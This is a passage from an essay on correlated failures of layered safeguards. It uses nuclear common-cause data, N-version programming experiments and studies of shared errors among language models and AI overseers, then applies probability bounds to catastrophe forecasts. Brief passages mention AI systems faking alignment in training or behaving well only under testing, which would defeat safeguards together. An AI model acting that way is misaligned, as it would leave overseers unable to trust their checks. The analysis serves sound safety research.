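Perfect dependence is extreme, but much weaker dependence is enough to make the product useless. Suppose some event with a probability of 2% disables all four layers at once, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. In the other 98% of cases, each layer must then fail with a probability of 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%. If those remaining failures are independent, the probability that all four layers fail is

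0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816⁴ ≈ 2.004%,

about 200 times the product. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Layers | Independence | With the shared cause | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.000% | 10% |

Layers after the second barely help, because they can reduce only the part of the risk that doesn't come from the shared cause. Even if the shared cause had a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 2%, it would still double the joint failure probability of the four layers.

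The developer could easily miss the shared cause, because each layer fails 10% of the time with or without it. The correlation between any two layers' failures is only about 0.18, which sounds weak. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same model of a shared cause to show how such correlations can mislead developers who combine several AI systems. Any two layers fail together 2.65% of the time, but even a developer who knew this for every pair could conclude only that all four fail together between 0 and 2.65% of the time.

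### Common causes in nuclear plants

A common-cause failure is the simultaneous failure of several components from one cause. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration, humidity and a shared manufacturing history among the possible causes. If one of these affects every component in a minimal cut set, it can trigger the top event by itself. Ferson and colleagues also note that common-cause failures can often dominate random hardware failures.

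The *Reactor Safety Study* chose a number between two bounds because it had little data on joint failures. Analysts now use records of actual failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. For a group of redundant components, the analyst counts the failure events that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, then divides each count by the total number of events to get the alpha factors.

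In pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.07% of failure-to-start events disable both pumps. Each of these events counts as a failure of both pumps, so they make up about 2.1% of any one pump's failures. Suppose, for illustration, that each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. Both would then fail from a shared cause about once in 47,000 attempts, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. When one pump fails, the other is about 21 times as likely to fail as usual, but it still starts about 98% of the time.

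The factor also depends on the cause of the first failure. For the same pumps, it is 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures. An engineer who learns that debris stopped one pump should worry more about the second pump than the average factor would justify.

These estimates are much better than assuming independence, but they have limits. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety but leaves less data for estimating the factors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also warns that modeling uncertainties can sometimes make common-cause failure look more likely than it is. AI safeguards have no comparable record, and they may differ from each other more than two pumps do, so we can't simply apply the 2% to them.

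### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Using different designs may not solve the problem, even though safeguards that work differently might be expected to have different weaknesses. Software engineers tried this approach with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. Its advocates expected the versions to fail independently.

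Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

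The 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already gone through millions of tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repeat, gives the number expected under independence as 127. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

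The excess is far greater for larger groups. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would have failed together about 0.45 times in a million tests. They did so 704 times, roughly 1,500 times as often. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. A forecaster who multiplies the failure rates of many safeguards assumes independence where the error is largest.

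The versions failed together partly because programmers found the same things difficult. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more versions, and the shared faults Knight and Leveson had analyzed by then all affected versions from both universities.

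### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students criticized the experiment for years. They argued that its student programmers had followed a casual process, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. They also pointed to their own study of six versions, in which identical faults were rare.

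In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had never tested whether failures were independent. The study counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as seemingly unrelated mistakes had done in Knight and Leveson's own versions. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the UCLA versions had less room to differ than their own.

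Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a later experiment led by NASA, with 20 program versions from four universities. It used a development method close to the one the critics favored, and one of those critics, John Kelly, took part. Failures were again not independent, which makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students. In Knight and Leveson's own study, the most experienced programmer had more than ten years of professional work, yet that programmer's version had faults that made it fail on the same inputs as the version by a student with no professional experience.

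Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works. Their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while majority votes among three versions failed on 0.004%, a nearly 20-fold improvement. Under independence, the same individual rates imply a more than 600-fold improvement. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra versions but would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

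In 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a "debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Michael Lyu had been one of the original critics. The size of the correlation may well depend on the program and the development method, but the evidence gives little support for assuming independence by default.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

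*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when independence predicted about 115. The excess looks smaller than in 1986, but pooling all the programs obscures much of the clustering. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 coincident failures, when independence predicted 2.7. Each of the other two languages also had 419. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle. Changing the language, the agent or the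 model did not reliably remove this mistake.

Voting helped here too. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group failed on more than 419. A majority could outvote one very bad program, but voting didn't help on inputs where two of the three programs failed because of the same mistake.

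### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, so a weakness the models share could make several AI-based safeguards fail at once. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

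Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Greater accuracy may therefore make errors rarer while making the remaining ones more alike. These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, which is needed to estimate the chance that every safeguard in a chain fails.

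Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. In the simulation, about 20% were. Not all of these rejections were errors, since 20 competent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. But multiplying the rejection rates would still underestimate the share of applicants rejected everywhere by a factor of about 60.

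Chen directly measured how often all the models in a group fail together. The Fréchet upper limit on that rate is the error rate of the most accurate model. The table compares this limit with Chen's results and also includes a test from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Test | Models | Upper limit | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 16.4% | 5.2% (17 of 330) |
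| Programming problems | 18 | 17.5% | 7.9% (5 of 63) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 15.4% | 0% (0 of 130) |
| Colombian law | 15 | 9.5% | 1.6% |

In mathematics, the 67 models came from 21 providers. If they had failed independently, all of them would have failed together on fewer than one problem in a million, even if each had been wrong on 80% of the problems. The actual rate was about a third of the upper limit and about two and a half times the 2.1% that Chen predicted by using a normal copula with the correlations between pairs of models. But the counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the actual rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

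The science result, which seems to contradict the others, depends on the question format. When Chen gave models 79 of the same questions without answer options, every model failed the same ten (12.7%). With options, some model in a large group will often guess correctly. This lowers the measured rate of joint failure without making the group safer, because nobody knows which model to trust. On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

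Faulty answer keys could also make errors look shared, since every model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checks this for rough numerical estimates, where the models' errors had correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the average shared error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main reason the models' errors clustered in that test.

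### When two models approve the same false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the Fréchet bounds to pairs of AI overseers. If one overseer wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both could wrongly accept the same claim up to 5% of the time, ten times the 0.5% expected under independence. An observer who sees only that the overseers agree can't tell a shared mistake from a correct verdict.

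The study tested 15 models on five sets of claims. It used either the models' written answers or a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Probes reduced the share of false claims accepted by both overseers from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

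Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared acceptance of false claims. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A joint failure rate depends on the separate error rates as well as the correlation, so a more independent overseer can still be a worse choice if it makes more mistakes.

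Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to raise the lower limit without knowing which claims are true. They presented pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both overseers accept both claims, they share an error, so their joint failure rate must be at least the share of claim pairs where this happens. The Fréchet lower limit, by comparison, was zero for every pair of probes. The new minimum can still be far too low, because it misses shared errors when the overseers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

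### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems, which means making them pursue the goals their developers intend. For each technique, they asked whether it could fail under each of seven general conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or systems pretending to be aligned during training.

Three of the seven techniques share almost all of their failure modes. One trains a model on human judgments of its answers, another trains it on an AI's judgments, and the third uses a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three fit easily into the usual way of training models, which is partly why they are vulnerable to the same conditions. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has very different failure modes from representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations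 of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only failure mode that clearly applies to both is dangerous generalization, where a system behaves well in training but not in new situations, and it applies to six of the seven techniques.

A shared failure mode could be the 2% event in the four-layer example, but Dung and Mai don't estimate its probability. Two techniques may also be vulnerable to the same condition without always failing when it occurs. The analysis relies on judgment and is not always consistent. For example, their table lists iterated amplification, a method that builds up a system's abilities through human-supervised subtasks, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their work exploratory and leave out monitoring and other protections that operate after training. Those protections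 may have more distinct weaknesses, so the results don't show that a developer's whole set of safeguards would fail together.

### How much testing would it take?

A developer can estimate a 10% failure rate for each of four layers from a few hundred tests. But to show with 95% confidence that all four fail together less than once in 10,000 occasions, the developer would have to test them jointly about 30,000 times without a joint failure. Multiplying the four separate estimates gives 1 in 10,000 without joint testing, but only by assuming that the layers fail independently, which the separate tests can't show.

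Testing becomes impractical for stricter targets. Knight and Leveson cite a US aviation standard of at most one critical failure in a billion hours of operation. Testing a single system to show this with the same confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that program versions fail independently at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

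These calculations also assume that the tests resemble the situations in which the safeguards are needed. The studies of student programs and exam questions measured ordinary errors on inputs that did not change in response to the safeguards. If an AI system behaves well during tests and differently afterward, 30,000 successful tests could all miss a cause that makes the safeguards fail together.

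## Is so wide an interval of any use?

If Carlsmith's six figures are marginal probabilities and their dependence is unknown, the probability of the catastrophe is between 0 and 40%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention learns very little from that. The interval excludes only probabilities above 40%, which a forecaster could exclude by estimating premise 3 alone.

Ferson and colleagues defend such bounds as a check on the assumption of independence, as does Williamson, who helped extend the Makarov bounds to p-boxes. Someone who multiplies six marginal probabilities and reports 5.1% has assumed independence to get a single number. Calculating the bounds without that assumption shows how much the answer relied on it. Iskandar similarly warns that a single, weakly supported joint model can make a result look more precise than it is.

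The interval's width is informative when it could have turned out narrow. If any one of a few unlikely events is enough to cause the outcome, the upper bound is barely above the probability under independence, so assuming independence can't understate the risk by much. If all of the same events must occur, the upper bound can be thousands of times the probability under independence. An analyst can compare the two results to see where to worry about dependence.

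The reply is weaker for a chain of contested steps, where the lower limit is nearly always zero and the upper limit is the probability of the least likely step. For most arguments like Carlsmith's, a reader can therefore predict that the interval will be wide without calculating it.

The width also shows only how large an error the independence assumption could have caused, and the actual error may be smaller. Carlsmith's 5.1% comes from conditional probabilities and doesn't rely on independence. So the interval is a good reason not to present a product of marginals as if the marginals alone implied it, but it can't replace the product as a forecast.

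### Averaging over possible dependences

A Bayesian, who expresses every kind of uncertainty as a probability, would treat the unknown dependence in the same way. The forecaster should decide how plausible each arrangement of the premises is, and report the average. With 90% credence in independence and 10% in perfect dependence, the result for the running example is

0.9 × 5.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.6%.

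Averaging several arrangements with the same marginal probabilities is legitimate. The average has those marginals too, so the resulting probability always lies inside the Fréchet bounds. But that probability is sensitive to small weights, since the 10% credence in perfect dependence contributes 4 of the 8.6 percentage points.

| Independence | Perfect dependence | Premises 3 and 5 never both true | Average |
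|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 5.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 0 | 6.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 8.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 12.1% |

A forecaster who chooses weights still has to do the hard work of conditioning. The first four premises are much more likely to be true together if the dependence is perfect, so under the 90–10 split, learning that they are true raises the credence in perfect dependence from 10% to 25%. Premise 5 then has a probability of 55% instead of 40%. A forecaster who finds 55% too high or too low should change the weights, and one who has no opinion about it has little basis for the 8.6%.

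Treating all possibilities equally is not necessarily safer, because there are several ways to do it and they give different averages. If every probability from 0 to 40% is equally plausible, the average is 20%. If the true value is equally likely to be above or below 5.1%, and every value on each side is equally plausible, the average is 12.6%. A single probability for the whole chain also doesn't fully describe the dependence. The 64 combinations of true and false premises have probabilities that must add up to 1 and match the six premises' individual probabilities, which leaves 57 numbers to choose.

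Bayesians can answer that people have to decide anyway, and that using rough weights is better than ignoring what they believe about dependence. That seems right for a forecaster who, like Carlsmith, has such beliefs. But readers can't recover the weights from the average, so the forecaster should report both.

### The maximum-entropy argument

There is also an argument for independence itself as the right answer when one knows only the marginals. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes promoted from the 1950s, recommends the distribution that adds the least information to what is known. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If p(c) is the probability of combination c, the entropy is

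H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Let q(c) be the probability of the same combination under independence. By a standard inequality, Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)) is never negative, and is zero only if p and q are the same. So H is at most −Σ p(c) log q(c). Since q(c) is a product with one factor per premise, log q(c) is a sum with one term per premise, and its average under p depends only on the marginals. The upper bound on entropy is therefore the same for every arrangement with the given marginals, and only independence reaches it.

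For premises 3 and 5, each at 40%, the entropy is 1.94 bits under independence, 1.52 under opposite dependence and 0.97 under perfect dependence.

Counting gives some intuition for this. Suppose someone picks 40 of 100 futures at random as those in which premise 3 holds, then picks 40 of the same 100 at random for premise 5. The two sets share 16 futures on average, and between 11 and 21 in more than 95% of cases, so most possible arrangements are close to independence.

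However, this counts every arrangement as equally likely, which amounts to assuming the point in dispute, that premise 5 is no more likely to be true in a future where premise 3 is true than in any other. Many arrangements look like independence because two things can be unrelated in many ways, but this is no evidence that the difficulty of alignment and the failure to contain AI systems are unrelated.

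The answer also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. With four combinations of premises 3 and 5, the maximum-entropy probability that both are true is 16%. Suppose the forecaster splits "both true" into a fast and a slow version, and assumes nothing about which is more likely. Maximizing the entropy over the resulting five possibilities raises the probability that both are true to 20%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

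Knowing that the premises are positively dependent doesn't change the maximum-entropy answer. Independence is the boundary case of positive dependence and still has the highest entropy, so the answer remains 5.1%, even though that is now the lowest probability the known facts allow. A forecaster who is sure that the premises support each other would report the same figure as one who thinks they might equally well conflict.

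Numerical knowledge about dependence does change the maximum-entropy answer. If premise 5 is 60% likely when premise 3 is true, the probability of the whole chain rises to 7.7%. Maximum entropy is a convenient way to fill in the remaining gaps once someone has estimated the most important dependences, but it is a poor reason to skip those estimates.

### A precaution that costs 1% of the loss

Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%, because the expected loss without it is then greater than its cost. Both 5.1% and 8.6% are well above 1%, but an interval from 0 to 40% includes values on both sides of that threshold.

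Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

- Interval dominance rejects an option if even its best expected result is worse than the worst expected result of some other option.
- Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a better expected result at every probability in the interval.
- The worst-case rule, called Γ-maximin, chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. (Γ is the set of probabilities under consideration.)

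Without the precaution, the expected loss is between 0 and 40. This range includes the precaution's cost of 1, so interval dominance rejects neither option. Maximality doesn't either, because doing nothing is better if the probability is below 1% and worse if it is above. If the forecaster knows that the dependence is positive, the probability is between 5.1% and 40%, so the expected loss without the precaution is at least 5.1 and both rules favor the precaution. If the precaution costs 50 instead of 1, both rules reject it under either interval, since doing nothing has an expected loss of at most 40.

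The table gives the verdicts for these and two other costs. In the columns for the two intervals, interval dominance and maximality agree.

| Cost | 0 to 40% | 5.1% to 40% | Worst-case rule, either interval | Single figure of 5.1% | Average of 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Take | Take | Take | Take |
| 7 | Open | Open | Take | Decline | Take |
| 30 | Open | Open | Take | Decline | Decline |
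| 50 | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |

Even a wide interval can settle a decision, as long as the cost of the precaution, as a fraction of the loss, lies outside it. But under interval dominance and maximality, an interval that starts at zero can never justify a precaution that costs anything, even a millionth of the loss. For cheap precautions, the most valuable information is therefore whatever raises the lower limit above zero, and the upper limit hardly matters.

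Maximality can decide some cases that interval dominance leaves open. Suppose the precaution still costs 1 but only halves the probability of the catastrophe. With an interval of 5.1% to 40%, the expected loss is between 3.6 and 21 with the precaution, and between 5.1 and 40 without it. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance cannot rank the two options. But both losses depend on the same unknown probability, and the precaution is better whenever that probability is above 2%. The whole interval lies above 2%, so the precaution is the better choice under maximality.

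The worst-case rule always gives an answer here, because it treats the catastrophe as if its probability were 40%. It would justify spending 39% of the loss on full protection, which is a lot for someone who thinks independence is nearly right. The rule can also lead to rejecting precautions. If critics described a chain of events by which the precaution might cause an equally large loss, and the least likely step had a probability of 45%, the worst expected loss with the precaution would be 46 instead of 1. Doing nothing would then be the better choice under the rule, however unlikely the whole chain was.

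### Bets that lose for certain

The bounds can also be used to catch sets of probabilities that can't all be right, even when the interval is wide. Someone who gives a necessary step a 40% chance can't consistently give the whole chain 50%.

A Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, is the classic way to show what is wrong with giving a chain of events a higher probability than one of its steps. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains the assumption that a person who gives an event a 40% chance should accept 40 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A bookmaker can then sell this person a contract on the chain for 50 cents and buy one on the step for 40 cents.

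| What happens | Person's gain on the prices | Chain contract | Step contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | −$0.10 | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.10 |
| The step but not the chain | −$0.10 | 0 | −$1 | −$1.10 |
| Not the step | −$0.10 | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 |

The person loses at least 10 cents in every case. The missing fourth case, in which the chain happens without the step, is impossible.

A similar set of bets guarantees a loss for anyone whose probability for the chain is below the lower limit. If someone gives each of six steps a 90% probability but the whole chain only 30%, the bookmaker sells them a contract on each step, for $5.40 in total, and buys one on the chain for 30 cents. If all six steps happen, the bookmaker pays out $6 and receives $1, for a profit of 10 cents. If at most five happen, the bookmaker pays out at most $5 and keeps at least 10 cents.

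Bruno de Finetti proved that such bets exist if and only if no probability distribution fits all the stated figures. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how inconsistent the figures are by using a linear program, much like Hailperin's, to find the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar staked. This profit equals the smallest margin of error that, if allowed on every figure, would make the whole set consistent. In the example with 40% and 50%, it is 5 cents, because moving both figures to 45% is enough.

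The bets above require a person who will both buy and sell at the same price. Someone who knows only that the chain's probability is between 0 and 40% can refuse to pay anything for the contract and refuse to sell it for less than 40 cents. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against that person, although the person may miss some good bets. This weakens the argument Bayesians sometimes make from Dutch books, that everyone should have a single probability for each event.

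The test is also easy to pass if Carlsmith's six figures are treated as marginal probabilities, because any probability from 0 to 40% for the chain is consistent with them. If the figures are conditional, only 5.1% is. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate, such as one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### How people do on the test

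People's probability estimates often exceed the upper limit. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and had worried about discrimination as a student. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts that 85% of respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This error is known as the conjunction fallacy, and 82% made it when they rated the statements from 1 to 9 instead. The average ratings were 5.6 for the conjunction and 3.5 for the single event.

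*The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* gives two explanations from later research. People often take a weighted average of the separate probabilities instead of multiplying them, and they are more likely to err when the evidence supports the added detail, as Linda's history does. Averaging would give a badly wrong answer for a long chain. The simple average of Carlsmith's six figures is 64%, well above the upper limit of 40%, and adding a seventh step at 95% would raise it further.

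The Linda problem tests only the upper limit. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* uses the whole Fréchet interval to assess human judgments. If someone assigns each of two statements a probability of 60%, the probability that both are true must be between 20% and 60%, so an answer of 10% is as inconsistent as one of 70%.

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, another group of researchers asked 1,451 Americans for the probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states, separately and in combination. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, analyzed the answers of 553 of them and gave GPT-5 the same questions. In 58.5% of the human judgments about two results both happening, people rated the combination as more probable than at least one of the results alone. In over a third of these,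 they rated it as more probable than each result alone.

That rate may exaggerate the confusion. The researchers counted any excess, however small, and participants answered with a slider from 0 to 100. Election results in different states also tend to be correlated, so the correct probability of a candidate winning two states is often close to the upper limit, and a small slip can push an answer over it. But small slips don't easily explain the answers that exceeded both separate judgments.

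### How language models do

In the same study, GPT-5 exceeded the upper limit in 18.8% of its judgments but almost never exceeded both separate probabilities. The conditions were unfavorable, because Imannezhad and colleagues told it to play the role of each participant, answer intuitively, and work with only its last seven answers in view.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) make the most direct use of the Fréchet bounds as a test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generated groups of related questions about future events, asked a model each question separately, and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule, "And", is exactly the Fréchet bounds on the conjunction of two events. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed it in about a quarter of cases. A failure meant a violation at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

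The same model failed a three-step version of the chain rule in 30% to 71% of cases, depending on the questions and the measure, as one would expect if equations are harder to satisfy than intervals. Chain rule failures were also among the best predictors of inaccurate forecasts, which suggests that a forecaster's conditional probabilities should be checked more closely than its marginals.

More recent models do better on simple conjunctions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs, each made up of an event and a conjunction containing it, and found violations in 0 to 10% of cases. But models may score well partly because the questions are familiar. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev two versions of a task like the Linda problem. Jev chose correctly in all 500 attempts at the original version and incorrectly in all 500 at an edited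 one.

Models give much more consistent probabilities when their earlier answers are in the same chat. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related probabilities, either in separate chats or in one. In separate chats, most models broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. The models can evidently apply the rules, but they don't draw on one fixed set of probabilities across chats. Asking for the steps and the total together is therefore a better way to get a model's estimate for a long chain, though the model may simply adjust the total to fit its earlier answers.

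Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about future stock returns in separate sessions. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and about 20 cents against the least consistent. Adding questions about two stocks together raised the profit against the most consistent model by about a quarter of a cent. Irrelevant details in the question could raise the profit tenfold.

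Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared direct probability estimates with estimates built up from parts. This is similar to comparing a single estimate of a catastrophe's probability with one made by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Seven models estimated the probability of a claim. In separate sessions, they estimated the probability of a hidden fact, such as whether a source was reliable, and the probability of the claim given each possibility. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and built-up estimates differed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

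Other models had larger gaps between their two answers. These gaps were a useful warning, because the two answers can't both be right. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, the answer it built up from steps was usually closer to the truth than its overall judgment, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro made larger errors in their built-up answers. There is thus no general rule for which answer to prefer. It is similarly unclear which of the superforecasters' two figures for Carlsmith's argument to trust, 0.2% from the steps or 1% overall.

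Removing inconsistencies doesn't by itself make forecasts much more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that answered related questions separately. One of their consistency rules was nesting, the rule behind a chain's upper limit, which says that a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that contains it. Mathematically moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set removed every violation but reduced the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, by only 2.8%.

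Yuan and colleagues then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. This reduced the error by 9.3% and the inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but finding out which requires looking at the reasoning behind them.
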